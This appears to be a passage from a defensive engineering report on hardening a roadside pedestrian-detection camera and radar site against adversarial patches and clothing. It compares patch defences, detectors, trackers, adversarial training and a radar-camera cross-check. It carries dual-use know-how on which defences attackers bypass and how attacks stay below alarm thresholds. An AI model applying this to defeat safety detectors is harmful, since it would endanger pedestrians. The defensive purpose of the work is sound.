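| CenterNet | 14.7% | 64.0% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| RetinaNet | 25.8% | 76.4% | 81.3% | 82.8% |
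| Mask R-CNN | 28.9% | 84.5% | 83.0% | 86.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.4% | 85.8% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Deformable DETR | 4.6% | 57.8% | 66.9% | 66.6% |

YOLOv7, the detector that resisted the patches best, did slightly worse with NutNet than with no defence. An operator therefore has to test a defence with the detector that the site uses.

Accuracy on clean images matters more at a roadside site than in a benchmark, because nearly all of the site's images are clean. NutNet lowers AP by 3.3 points on clean images and raises it by 45.8 on attacked ones. If AP is treated as a simple average, NutNet improves the overall result only when more than 6.7% of images contain a patch, or about 1.6 hours a day. NAPGuard lowers AP by just 0.02 points on clean images, and its threshold is less than a minute a day. This comparison is rough, since an attack can hide the same person for many images in a row, which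 is more dangerous than scattered misses. But it suggests choosing NAPGuard over NutNet unless retraining on the site's footage removes most of NutNet's loss on clean images. Lin and colleagues measured a loss of only 0.4% for NutNet in their own tests.

### Speed

A camera that takes 25 images a second delivers one every 40 ms, and this comparison assumes that the site sends its message every 100 ms. None of the defences finishes within 40 ms, though SAC comes close. SAC, Ad-YOLO and NutNet finish within 100 ms, leaving 29 to 56 ms for everything else if the steps run one after another. The site could process ten images a second instead of 25, as the earlier calculation of tolerable gaps assumed.

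Copies of the table by Zheng and colleagues give different running times for NAPGuard and LGS, and the difference determines whether either is fast enough. The operator should time both on the cabinet's own computer, and NutNet too, because Lin and colleagues found that it added only 8% to the detector's running time, much less than 71 ms would suggest. The benchmark images are also small. A 1280-by-720 image has more than five times as many pixels, so most methods would take longer unless the software shrinks it first.

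PAD takes about 32 seconds to process one image, and a pedestrian walks 45 m in that time, so it is too slow to warn drivers. It could still find patches on stationary objects, such as the parked van in the threat model, by checking one image a minute on a spare processor.

### Finding the patch and finding the person

NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other method, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise against judging a defence by how accurately it finds patches. For example, against one texture pattern, NAPGuard's masks matched the true patches slightly better than NutNet's, but the detector found people with 68% AP after NAPGuard and 80% after NutNet. This is probably because a pattern can stop working once part of it is covered, so a rough mask may be enough. However, a mask that spreads too far also hides the person.

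Large patches show the same trade-off. The defences found them more easily than small ones, but AP for people was lower after removal, presumably because less of the person remained visible. The fill colour mattered little, though black worked slightly better than grey. Redrawing the area gave mixed results.

Natural-looking patches were the hardest to remove. Against two of them, both pictures of dogs, NAPGuard raised AP by only 8 and 3 points, compared with 43 points against a strong ordinary patch. SAC made practically no difference. But these patches are weaker. Without a defence, the detector still found people wearing them with 73% and 71% AP, compared with 37% for the ordinary patch. With NAPGuard, AP was between 74% and 81% for all three patches.

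Zheng and colleagues disagree with Wu and colleagues about why natural-looking patches are difficult to defend against. They found that these patches differ little from ordinary ones in fine detail, but that the overall statistics of the images are far from those of the patches defences usually train on. If they are right, a defence needs more varied training examples rather than a better measure of fine detail.

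For appearing attacks, the choice of defense matters more than the attacker's goal. NutNet and PAD removed every false person in the benchmark's tests. Ad-YOLO sometimes made the results worse because it could still label the patch as a person.

### Attackers who know the defence

Zheng and colleagues reused the adaptive attacks from the original papers on SAC, Z-Mask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet. For the other defences, they designed attacks in which the pattern had to fool both the detector and the defence. SAC was easy to bypass, as was LGS, which fails against smoother patterns. NutNet was easier to bypass than DIFFender in the benchmark, although Lin and colleagues had argued that fooling NutNet and fooling the detector are conflicting goals.

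PAD resisted attacks well because the attacker cannot easily calculate how a change to the pattern affects its large segmentation network. DIFFender benefits from randomness, which makes each run slightly different. These obstacles make an effective attack harder to compute, but one may still exist, and someone may find it with a better method. Jedi and Z-Mask have a sounder basis for resisting attacks because they look for properties that make a patch effective. An attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch.

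The four defences that best resisted adaptive attacks are all too slow for a 100 ms message cycle, and three of them are also the least accurate in the benchmark. No method tested was fast, accurate and resistant. For live images, the operator has to choose a fast defence and accept that an attacker who has studied it may defeat it.

Retraining narrows the gap for patterns that were not designed to defeat the defence. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on most of their own patches and tested them on two wearable patterns left out of the training. The table gives average precision (AP) for detecting people before and after retraining.

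| Defence | Cloak pattern, before | Cloak pattern, after | T-shirt pattern, before | T-shirt pattern, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2% | 71.3% | 34.3% | 64.5% |
| NAPGuard | 52.2% | 73.2% | 50.2% | 70.9% |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.3% | 22.4% | 8.2% | 37.5% |

Retraining NAPGuard on an older set of 1,011 images made it worse on both patterns. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of patches in their own dataset, but that dataset is also much larger, so the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of size.

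*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes a limit to this approach. Its experiments retrained a YOLOv10 detector against patches, optimised new patches against the retrained detector, and repeated the cycle. The hardened detectors improved, but newer patches still reduced their accuracy. An operator who retrains a defence should therefore expect to retrain it again.

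### From a phone at 9 m to a camera on a mast

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 of their patches and photographed them with an iPhone at 3, 6 and 9 m, in five levels of light and from angles of −90° to 90°, producing 540 images. Defences that did well on the digital images mostly did well on these too. The exception was PAD, which sometimes mistook people for patches and blacked them out. At a roadside site, that mistake would hide a pedestrian even when there was no attack.

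The test supports the claim that removing a printed patch can work in the physical world, but it is much weaker evidence for a camera on a mast. There were 18 images per patch, so very few can have covered each combination of distance, light and angle. The results also come from single images, so they do not show how many times in a row the detector would miss a person, and the site's limit is 15. The angles appear to be sideways turns rather than the view from above that a camera on a mast would have.

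Some of these trends can be applied cautiously to a roadside camera. The patches weakened with distance, with AP rising from 60% to 85% by 9 m, which is encouraging for a camera that looks 30 m down the road. Defences did 30 to 50% worse when the camera was within about 30° of facing the patch, and mounting the camera on a mast does not avoid those angles. At the downward angle of 9.5° calculated earlier, the pattern on a shirt appears only 1% shorter than from straight ahead. Defences also did worse in dim light, so the site should test them at night.

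Distance also makes the patch harder to find. Through the same lens, a person 30 m from the mast appears about a third as tall as one 9 m from the phone. The best evidence of this effect comes from *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a study on autonomous driving. In its tests, NAPGuard reached 99% average precision (AP) on the type of photographs it was trained on, but only 43 to 58% on four sets of high-resolution images. It often drew boxes that were too small or missed the patch. PAD mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches.

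Shrinking the image makes this worse. Reducing a 1280-by-720 frame to the benchmark's width of 416 pixels shrinks a pedestrian of 30 by 65 pixels to about 10 by 21. The defence should instead process the crossing and the pavement as separate crops at full resolution. Since the camera is fixed, the operator only has to choose the crops once.

### Newer defences

Several defences have appeared since the benchmark. *PatchBlock* (2026) is the most relevant to a cabinet computer because it runs on the CPU while the detector uses the GPU. Its person-detection tests used YOLOv4 on two public datasets rather than roadside footage. *AntiStyler* (2026) removes the patch's visual style from the image. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) aims to handle unfamiliar patches and natural image noise together, which would suit a camera exposed to rain and darkness. Before choosing one of these over NAPGuard or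 NutNet, an operator needs results for both defences on the same roadside images.

### Using a patch defence at a site

A defence that covers part of the image can hide a pedestrian by mistake. To prevent this, the software can run the detector on both the original and the altered image and keep the boxes from either. This requires a second detector run and brings back any false detections of people that the defence had removed, but it is usually worthwhile at a site whose main task is to avoid missing anyone.

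The software can also raise an alarm when the defence detects a patch. The clean-image results above don't give a false-alarm rate, because a defence could mark the same shop sign in every image without affecting AP for people. The operator should run the defence on several weeks of recordings and exclude fixed objects that trigger it repeatedly. Passing vehicles with unusual paintwork will still trigger it, so the software should raise an alarm only after several detections in a row, as it does for the camera and radar checks.

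Some adversarial patterns cannot be removed without also removing most of the person from the image. *PBCAT* (2025) notes that most defences are designed for patches, not for textures that cover a large area, such as a whole set of clothes. Even a perfect defence would black out all of the wearer except the head and hands. When the software blacks out a person-sized area and then detects nobody there, it should report that part of the road as unobserved.

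## Choosing and training the detector and tracker for high-mounted cameras

Removing an adversarial pattern doesn't help when it covers a whole outfit, so the site needs a detector that recognises people despite the pattern and a tracker that keeps following someone the detector briefly misses.

The best evidence on both comes from Huang and colleagues, who designed their AdvSerial clothing to defeat cameras on masts. The clothing also evaded the patch detector NAPGuard, which flagged only 1 of 525 photographs of people wearing it, compared with 378 and 352 for two rival patterns. Huang and colleagues attribute the higher counts to sharper seams between the rival patterns' repeated tiles.

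### Filming the clothing from mast height

Huang and colleagues optimised the pattern on rendered people moving through real footage from roadside cameras. They measured its effect on 3,696 rendered images with backgrounds that were not used in the optimisation. They also printed it on real clothes and filmed the wearers with a Hikvision surveillance camera, 3 m up indoors and 5 m up outdoors. They attacked eight standard detectors trained on MS COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. The results therefore apply to a site that installs a downloaded detector without further training on views from a mast or on adversarial patterns.

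In the physical test, YOLO-v5 scored the wearer below the 0.5 threshold in 392 of 525 images, or 75%. It found people in ordinary clothes in nearly every image. It detected the wearer in 36% of images when they were walking, 16% when they were running and only 9% when they were standing. Huang and colleagues think that moving limbs break up the pattern and expose more of the body.

A site that takes ten images a second can tolerate 15 misses in a row on a 50 km/h road. If misses were independent, the chance of the detector missing a person wearing the pattern in 15 consecutive images would be about 1 in 700 if the person is walking and 1 in 4 if the person is standing. Real misses come in clusters, so both estimates are too low. Standing is the more dangerous case because the tracker's predictions cannot reliably make up for the missed detections. These rates come from ten short videos and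 one detector, with a pattern made for that detector.

### Viewing angle and weather

In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, with the camera 10 m from the person wearing the adversarial pattern, the attack succeeded nearly every time at downward camera angles up to 60° and 57% of the time between 80° and 90°. Two older patterns succeeded more than 75% of the time at those steepest angles. These results weaken their suggestion that cameras looking down at more than 45° offer some natural protection because the wearer's head and shoulders hide part of the pattern.

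Steep angles also cover very little ground. A camera 5 m up views the ground at 60° or steeper only within 2.9 m of its mast. Hanging it 8 m above the middle of a crossing extends that to 4.6 m in each direction, which might cover the crossing but not the pavement beside it.

Viewing the wearer from a different side may help more than raising the camera. In the physical test at 3 m, the attack's success rate against YOLO-v2 and YOLO-v3 fell close to zero from a few directions behind the wearer. The simulation had predicted at least 95% success from behind, so it is unreliable for that view. A second camera across the junction, already useful against dazzling, would see the wearer's other side.

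Huang and colleagues tested the effect of weather in a simulator, with the camera 8 to 12 m away and looking down at 60°. The table gives the share of people missed, with the range across five versions of the pattern, each made for a different detector.

| Conditions | Missed in ordinary clothes | Missed in patterned clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 6% | 29–46% |
| Hard rain | 7% | 21–43% |
| Foggy rain | 14% | 57–79% |
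| Fog | 26% | 56–79% |
| Clear night | 31% | 54–79% |

At night the detector missed almost a third of people even without an attack, so better lighting at the crossing would help every night, whether or not anyone wears adversarial clothing. *The Unseen Adversaries*, which tested general photographs, also found that patches do more damage when natural noise degrades the image.

### Which detectors resisted the pattern

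Attackers often have to optimise a pattern on one detector and hope that it works on another. Huang and colleagues made a pattern for YOLO-v2, a 2017 detector, and tried it on three newer ones. YOLO-v8n found 64% of the people wearing it and YOLO-v10n found 67%, but YOLO-v12n found 92%. YOLO-v12n also found at least 93% of the people wearing each of seven patterns by other researchers. The three newer detectors need similar amounts of computation, so size does not explain the difference.

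An operator who runs an older YOLO version can therefore gain some protection just by upgrading. But the test does not show how well YOLO-v12n resists a pattern made for it, and patterns made for a more similar model may transfer better. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* reports that patches made for YOLOv10 also affected other detectors in a test of 21 models from YOLO versions 9 to 12.

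*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 detectors in simulation, using 13 published attacks on person detection. On average, detectors lost less than 20% of their recall for people. The YOLO series, EfficientNet and RTMDet resisted the attacks best among one-stage detectors, and DDQ stood out among transformers, a newer type of network. Detectors that were more accurate on clean images were not reliably more resistant to attack, so an operator cannot choose one by the usual accuracy rankings.

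That seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, whose attack worked especially well on YOLO detectors. The results probably differ because Lian and colleagues reused existing patterns, most of them made for older detectors, while Huang and colleagues made new ones for the detectors they attacked. The ranking is useful against an attacker who downloads a pattern, but not against one who makes a pattern for the site's detector.

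The evidence on Faster R-CNN is contradictory. In Huang and colleagues' main comparison, the YOLO-v2 pattern has a success rate of 77 to 79% against it at overlaps up to 0.5, which is the source of the 79% quoted earlier. In their discussion of transfer between detectors, patterns made for YOLO have a success rate of only 4 to 30%. The main comparison may have used a pattern made for Faster R-CNN, which would explain the difference, but its caption names YOLO-v2. An operator considering Faster R-CNN for its resistance to YOLO patterns should test it before relying on either figure.

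### Trackers that lose a person for three seconds

The choice of tracker mattered more than the choice of detector. Huang and colleagues ran four trackers on video that appears to come from a simulated junction with a camera 4.5 m up. They do not give the frame rate, so the times below assume 25 frames a second, the rate of their surveillance camera.

| Tracker | Longest gap, ordinary clothes | Longest gap, patterned clothes | Length of the patterned gap |
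|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 10 frames | 74 frames | 3.0 s |
| ByteTrack | 8 frames | 47 frames | 1.9 s |
| QDTrack | 13 frames | 13 frames | 0.5 s |
| SiamRPN++ | 6 frames | 8 frames | 0.3 s |

DeepSORT could lose track of a pedestrian for longer than the 2.7 seconds of warning that a driver at 50 km/h needs. ByteTrack's tracking gap also exceeds the 1.5 seconds of slack at that speed. The gaps with QDTrack and SiamRPN++ would fit within even the 0.8 seconds available at 80 km/h.

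The difference follows from what each tracker uses. DeepSORT and ByteTrack link the boxes that the detector supplies. ByteTrack also uses low-confidence boxes, which ought to help, but the pattern pushed the scores below even its lower limit. QDTrack learns to compare the appearance of many regions in successive images, which partly makes up for missing detections. SiamRPN++ doesn't need a detector once it has started, because it stores a small picture of the target and searches each new image for the closest match.

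A tracker can also lengthen the detector's gaps. In the simulated junction, YOLO-v2 missed the wearer for about 11 consecutive frames in the median video and 29 in the worst. If the two tests are comparable, DeepSORT's 74-frame gap is more than twice as long as that worst case, probably because trackers of this kind delete a track after too many misses and then need several new detections to start another. A site that keeps DeepSORT or ByteTrack should hold lost tracks for longer and let a single detection near the predicted position revive a lost track.

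QDTrack's tracking failures rose from 15% to 29%, and its tracks broke into more pieces. Broken tracks are a problem for a surveillance system that follows one person across a city. A roadside site mainly has to detect that somebody is at the crossing and measure their speed, so several short breaks do less harm there than one long one. A rival pattern caused more failures with QDTrack (37%), but the longest gap was only 12 frames.

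SiamRPN++ is limited in a different way because it needs another component to supply the first box. At the detection rates measured above, and again assuming independent misses, the detector would have a 99% chance of finding a walking wearer at least once in ten images, but only a 60% chance of finding a standing one. A template tracker could turn that single detection into a continuous track. It would do the same with a false detection, so the software should drop a template track if nothing else confirms it within a few seconds. Template trackers can also be attacked, and *FlyTrap* (2025) describes a physical attack on systems that follow a single target by camera.

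An operator could reasonably run QDTrack or a similar appearance-based tracker on everyone in view and start a template tracker on each new person near the crossing. Huang and colleagues tested each tracker alone, so the operator would have to check that the combination keeps the gaps short.

### Giving the detector several images at once

Some detectors combine the current image with earlier ones, so when an attack is brief, they may still detect a person they would miss in the current image alone. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, attacked detectors on nuScenes, a dataset recorded by six cameras on a car. The dataset's score runs from 0 to 1 and combines average precision with errors in position, size and speed. When only the current image was attacked, adding a clean earlier image raised the score from 0.15 to 0.21 for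 one detector and from 0.11 to 0.16 for another. Without an attack, the same detectors scored about 0.4 to 0.5.

A person in patterned clothing wears the pattern in every frame. Xie and colleagues also attacked every frame given to the BEVFormer detector. Memory of earlier frames lowered the larger version's score from 0.159 to 0.145 but raised the smaller version's from 0.132 to 0.159. The error stored in the memory grew over the first three frames and then levelled off. *See No Evil* (2025) reports a similar limit for trackers on driving video. A tracker with no memory lost nearly a third of its accuracy after one corrupted frame. A tracker with a memory of eight frames, about a third of a second at 25 frames a second, withstood brief interference, but persistent attacks gradually weakened its protection.

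Huang and colleagues also used nuScenes to test their clothing on Sparse4D-v3, which combines views from several cameras over time. The share of missed people rose from 36% to 66%, and AP fell from 60% to 52%. They attribute the effect to training on sequences of images, but an older T-shirt pattern not optimised for sequences raised the share to 65%, so that may not be the reason. These are street-level views from a car, and results might differ for a mast camera.

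Multi-frame detection is therefore worth having for glare, passing lorries and patterns that work only intermittently, but a site should not rely on it against patterned clothing. Because the camera is fixed, the software can also compare each image with a stored picture of the empty crossing and mark anything the size of a person, even if the detector misses it. A patterned coat differs from asphalt as much as a plain one does. The software would also mark shadows and blown litter, and it must not absorb someone who stands still for long into the stored picture. Huang and colleagues call for defences that take account of motion but do not test any.

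### Training the detector on attacks

Adversarial training shows the detector attacked images during training, together with the correct boxes, so that it learns to find people in spite of the disturbance. Formally, it looks for the network weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where x is a training image, y the correct boxes, δ a disturbance within set limits, f the detector and L its error. The inner step finds the disturbance that does the most harm, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that harm.

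It is hard to choose training disturbances that prepare the detector for patterns it has never seen. *PBCAT* combines two kinds. Each object has a 50% chance of receiving a square patch at a random position. The method divides the square into 64 pieces and keeps the half where a change would increase the detector's error most. It also adds faint noise to the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness levels.

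Both parts were necessary. A Faster R-CNN detector trained on whole patches alone reached 35% AP against a standard patch but less than 2% against patterned clothing. Larger training patches did not solve this, probably because they destroy too much of the person for the network to learn anything. The faint noise covers the whole body but leaves it recognisable.

The table gives AP for people before and after this training. The attacker had full access to each detector and optimised the patterns against it. The patch images were photographs of people, and the clothing images were renderings of people.

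| Detector | Patch on the body | Repeating clothing pattern | Camouflage-style clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37% → 78% | 0.2% → 60% | 0.3% → 56% |
| FCOS | 54% → 58% | 0% → 55% | 0.1% → 26% |
| DN-DETR | 2% → 56% | 0.3% → 17% | 3% → 57% |

Patch-removal methods achieved at most 6% AP against the clothing in the same tests. The hardened Faster R-CNN also detected people in most frames of four videos with real adversarial clothes, though the paper gives no count. Adversarial training does not increase running time at the site because it changes only the network's weights.

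Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, which is affordable for a supplier or a city with many sites. But the method starts from a network already hardened on a large image collection, which is an obstacle for many operators. Such networks existed for the common ResNet-50 but not for the custom networks inside YOLO detectors, so *PBCAT* left YOLO out.

### What hardening costs on ordinary images

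Early adversarial training greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) reports a loss of nearly 30% for a detector called SSD. Newer methods lose far less. The hardened Faster R-CNN fell from 96.2% to 95.4% AP on clean photographs of people. By the same rough calculation as for patch removal, the benefit of hardening outweighs that loss if attacks take up more than about 28 minutes a day. *IPG* (2025) trained on equal shares of clean and patched images to protect clean accuracy, but that accuracy still fell somewhat.

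A hardened detector's average score over a set of photographs can hide a loss in detecting distant pedestrians. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested a detector hardened only with faint noise. It became easier to fool as the person wearing the adversarial clothes moved away, probably because this kind of training weakens the detection of small objects. Most pedestrians in a junction camera's images are small, so before installing a hardened detector, the operator should compare its recall with the old detector's on distant pedestrians in ordinary clothes.

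The share of patched objects in the training data also matters. Too few teach the detector little, while too many may lead it to treat the patch as part of a person and report people who are not there. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* put patches on a quarter of the people. YOLOv10's AP on clean images, averaged over strict and loose overlap requirements, fell only from 0.59 to 0.58, so a YOLO detector can be hardened with little loss of clean accuracy. The experiment did not test adversarial clothing.

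### Patterns made for the hardened detector

Zhang, Hu and colleagues dressed two people in several sets of printed clothes and filmed them from all sides at 4 m. Clothes designed to fool an ordinary Faster R-CNN hid the wearer from that detector in 96% of images, but from the hardened version in only 5%. Clothes designed to fool the hardened version hid the wearer from it in 77%. Another set, optimised against three versions of the detector at once, succeeded in at least 65% of images against each of the nine defences tested. The success rate with NAPGuard was 96%, the same as with no defence.

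These results also cast doubt on the figures in the table above. The detector hardened with faint noise kept 31 to 40% AP against the clothing attacks in *PBCAT*, but only 6% against the stronger, rendered clothing pattern of Zhang, Hu and colleagues. Nobody has published a test of the *PBCAT* detector against that pattern, so its 56 to 60% may also be too high. It would probably still do better than an unhardened detector.

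Repeated retraining helps only if the operator keeps the old patches in the training set. When *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* trained each new YOLOv10 on only the latest three patches, the new detector did worse against the previous patches than its predecessor had. Training on all earlier patches solved that problem. The attacker still needs less computation than the operator. Computing one new patch took about three and a half hours on a single graphics card, while each retraining ran through the roughly 118,000 images of MS COCO 100 times.

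However, an attacker needs a copy of the hardened detector to compute such a patch directly. Unless the detector is one that anyone can download, an operator can reasonably treat its weights like a password, keeping them encrypted in the cabinet and replacing them if a computer is stolen.

### Running two unlike detectors

Running two detectors of different types makes an attack harder. If a YOLO detector misses 75% of the people wearing adversarial patches in a set of images and Faster R-CNN misses 30%, both miss 22.5% if their errors are independent. In practice the errors will overlap, since darkness and distance affect both detectors, so the combined miss rate will be higher. The site reports a pedestrian if either detector finds one, so it also reports the false detections of both.

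The benefit depends on which detectors are paired. Huang and colleagues found that patterns made for Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, fooled YOLO detectors about 74% of the time, while YOLO patterns fooled Deformable DETR in 16 to 62% of cases. *PBCAT* tested its three hardened detectors against patches made for one another. Faster R-CNN and FCOS resisted each other's patches well, with AP of 80 to 81%. Between FCOS and DN-DETR, AP in one direction was only 60%, hardly better than against patches made for the attacked detector itself.

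Attackers are also working on patterns that fool several detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports that attacking confidence, box position and the removal of duplicate boxes together gives higher success rates across detectors than earlier methods. The clothes that defeated nine defences show that optimising against several versions of a detector at once can work, though all nine defences protected the same underlying detector.

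A second detector is also useful even when its accuracy is modest. The adversarial clothing triggers no patch alarm, but the software can record when one detector finds a person and the other doesn't, and raise an alarm if the mismatch persists. This check fails if the same pattern fools both detectors, because both would report an empty crossing.

Computing power limits the choice of detector. Faster R-CNN needs about 180 billion operations per image, Deformable DETR 78 billion and YOLO-v12n 6.5 billion. A cabinet computer that cannot run Faster R-CNN on every image could run it on every third one, or only on a crop of the crossing and its pavements. At ten images a second, running it on every third image still gives the system five chances to find a pedestrian within the 1.5 seconds of slack.

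## Checking the radar and the camera against each other

A printed pattern can fool two camera detectors at once, but it should not change a radar echo. If the radar tracks a person at the kerb and the camera's detector finds nobody there, one of them is wrong. Software that compares the two results can detect this disagreement without identifying the kind of attack that caused it, but fusion software often doesn't make the comparison.

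### Why fusion is not a check

When one sensor fails, the fused estimate may also be wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of this problem in five published camera-radar models, using the nuScenes driving data. Two of the models detect objects and three estimate distances. The team attacked one sensor at a time. They blurred or distorted the front camera's images in eight ways, and they corrupted the radar data by making the measured distances wrong, adding false points or removing real ones.

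The table shows the results for CRN, one of the two object detection models. Mean average precision (mAP) is AP averaged over the object classes.

| Attack on CRN | mAP before | mAP after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild vertical blur in the camera image | 0.473 | 0.407 | −14% |
| Strong vertical blur in the camera image | 0.473 | 0.354 | −25% |
| 70% of radar points removed | 0.575 | 0.559 | −3% |
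| 50% more radar points, all false | 0.575 | 0.537 | −7% |
| 10% more radar points, all false | 0.575 | 0.582 | +1% |

The camera and radar tests started from different baselines, so comparing percentages is fairer than comparing scores. Adding a few false points improved the result slightly, which suggests that differences of about 0.01 mean little, but the difference between the sensors is much larger than that.

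Zhou and colleagues explain that models combining camera and radar data usually take object proposals from the camera first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This filters out radar ghosts, but it also discards the radar evidence needed to check the camera. If a pattern hides a pedestrian from the camera's detector, the detector proposes no object at her position, and the software drops her radar echo as clutter.

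The test removed a share of all the radar points, but jamming can remove all of a pedestrian's points and leave most of a truck's. The small effect seen in the test therefore doesn't prove that these models withstand jamming.

Camera-lidar fusion has the same weakness. In *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023), attacks on the camera alone cut the average mAP of five fusion models from 0.824 to 0.353.

A site can still use fusion for its normal output, but it has to store separate lists of radar tracks and camera boxes for the check. Anowar's design already produces these lists.

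### Building the check

The radar and the camera first need a shared clock. The A9 radars measured 20 times a second and a typical camera takes 25 images a second, so the two rarely measure at the same moment. The software should therefore use each track's speed to calculate where the object was when the camera took the image. If it used the nearest radar measurement, which can be up to 25 ms away, a car at 50 km/h would be as much as 35 cm out of place.

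The software then projects that position into the image. In the simplest camera model, an object at a distance z along the camera's axis and x metres to the side appears at the horizontal pixel

u = u₀ + f·x/z

where u₀ is the middle of the image and f is the focal length in pixels. A camera that spreads 60° over 1,280 pixels has f = 640/tan 30°, or about 1,108. At 30 m, half a metre to the side is therefore 18 pixels. The vertical position follows from the camera's height and the assumption that the object stands on the road.

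The operator finds the camera's exact position and direction by calibration, for example by driving a car with accurate satellite positioning through the junction. The landmark test for a turned camera also detects when this calibration is no longer valid.

Next, the software draws a gate around the projected point and looks for a camera box inside it. The gate should be wider than it is tall because direction is the radar's weakest measurement. A one-degree error in direction moves the point about 20 pixels sideways, while a 1 m error in distance moves it only about 6 pixels up or down at 30 m from a 5 m mast.

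If the radar's direction is uncertain by 1° and the camera's calibration by 0.5°, the sideways errors at 30 m are 0.52 m and 0.26 m. Assuming these errors are independent, the total is √(0.52² + 0.26²), or about 0.58 m. A gate extending three times that distance to each side, about 1.7 m, would include nearly all correct matches.

Another pedestrian could easily be within 1.7 m, so the software should let each camera box match only one radar track. If the camera detects only one of two people, one track is then left unmatched. This fails if the radar merges the two people into one track, as it may when they walk side by side at the same speed. The check could then miss a person whose patterned coat hides them from the camera, because the merged track would match their companion's box.

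The software must also account for objects hidden from the camera. It draws a line from the camera to the object's position and checks whether a tree, a pole or a nearer vehicle crosses it. If so, the camera's failure to detect the object doesn't count as a miss. This exception needs a time limit, because otherwise the software would ignore misses behind a van parked in front of the crossing for as long as it stood there. After the limit, the site should report that the camera does not cover that area.

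Each sensor also has areas where it works badly even with a clear view. Kohnert and colleagues suspected that an unfavourable angle contributed to their radar's poor view of the third lane, and they cite measurements in which a vehicle's reflection varied by up to 30 dB with the viewing angle. By the range formula used earlier for jamming, a 30 dB drop shortens the detection range by a factor of 5.6, so a vehicle that the radar can detect up to 100 m away at the best angle could be undetectable beyond 18 m at the worst.

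Because the site is fixed, the operator can divide the road into zones and use a few weeks of recordings to measure how often each sensor misses what the other one detects. These measurements are only useful if nobody was attacking the site during the recordings, so somebody should review a sample of the video.

### A worked example

The camera sometimes misses an object even without an attack, so the software checks several images before raising an alarm. Suppose the camera normally misses a radar-tracked object in 5% of images, and in 80% of them when the object carries an adversarial pattern. The software looks at ten images at a time and raises an alarm if the camera missed the object in at least six.

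If the misses are independent, the chance of at least m misses in n images is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to n

where p is the chance of missing the object in one image and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of n. With p = 0.8, six or more misses occur in 96.7% of groups of ten. With p = 0.05, they occur in about 2.8 groups per million. A camera that takes 25 images a second produces 216,000 groups a day, so an object that is in view all day causes about 0.6 false alarms.

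| Misses needed in 10 images | Attacks detected, 80% of images missed | Attacks detected, 64% of images missed | False alarms a day per continuously tracked object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.4% | 89% | 14 |
| 6 | 96.7% | 73% | 0.6 |
| 7 | 88% | 49% | 0.02 |
| 8 | 68% | 24% | 0.0003 |

The third column uses the rate at which Huang and colleagues' clothing hid a walking person from YOLO-v5. At that rate, the six-miss rule detects 73% of attacks in the first ten images, but the person is usually in view for longer. Using three groups of ten images raises the figure to 98% and takes 1.2 seconds, which is within the 1.5 seconds of slack at 50 km/h.

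Each real object is in view for only part of the day. If 6,000 cars a day use an approach and each is in view for 5 seconds, the radar tracks them for a combined 8.3 hours. That gives 0.2 false alarms a day for one approach and 0.8 for four, just within the earlier limit of one a day.

If the software tests the latest ten images after every new image, instead of waiting for ten fresh ones, it reacts faster, but false alarms per tracked object rise from 0.6 to about 3.3 a day.

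Six misses in ten images are stronger evidence of an attack in some zones than in others. Where the camera normally misses 5% of objects, they are about 33,000 times more likely under attack than without one. In a distant zone where it normally misses 30%, they are only 2.4 times more likely. The software should therefore set the alarm level for each zone from the site's own recordings.

### Misses come in runs

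The false-alarm figures assume independent misses, but real misses come in clusters. For example, a pedestrian bending over a pushchair has an unusual pose in every image until she straightens up, so the detector may miss her several times in a row.

Suppose the camera still misses the object in 5% of images overall, but the misses come in gaps one second long. Each gap contains 25 images and always triggers the alarm. An object in view all day would cause 4,320 false alarms instead of 0.6. Even if only one missed image in a hundred belonged to such a gap, there would be 43 false alarms.

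Measured gaps are much longer than they would be if misses were independent. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, a gap of six frames would occur about once a month for an object in constant view. In the simulated junction of Huang and colleagues, the longest gaps for pedestrians in ordinary clothes were 6 to 13 frames, depending on the tracker.

*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) measured the YOLOv3 detector's gaps, the runs of consecutive images in which it missed an object, during ten minutes of simulated driving. The malware then hid a crossing pedestrian for 14 images in a row, and the paper reports that its attacks stayed within the 99th percentile of the detector's ordinary gaps. If misses were independent, the detector would have to miss the pedestrian in 70% of images for one gap in a hundred to last that long. The ordinary gaps were this long partly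 because the study counted a badly placed box as a miss. A 14-image gap lasted 0.9 seconds, and because the malware timed the attack, the car hit the pedestrian in 119 of 144 runs.

An attacker who knows the alarm level can keep an attack just below it. The operator should set the longest permitted gap according to the slack in the warning time, not the detector's usual performance, because a poor detector would otherwise give the attacker a longer gap.

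Adding more images helps less than it would if the images were independent. *TRIM* (2026) monitors the internal activity of a 3D object detection network to recognise when the network is failing. When set to catch 95% of failures, the monitor raised a false alarm in 83% of normal cases using one frame and in 77% using eight, a far smaller improvement than eight independent frames would have given.

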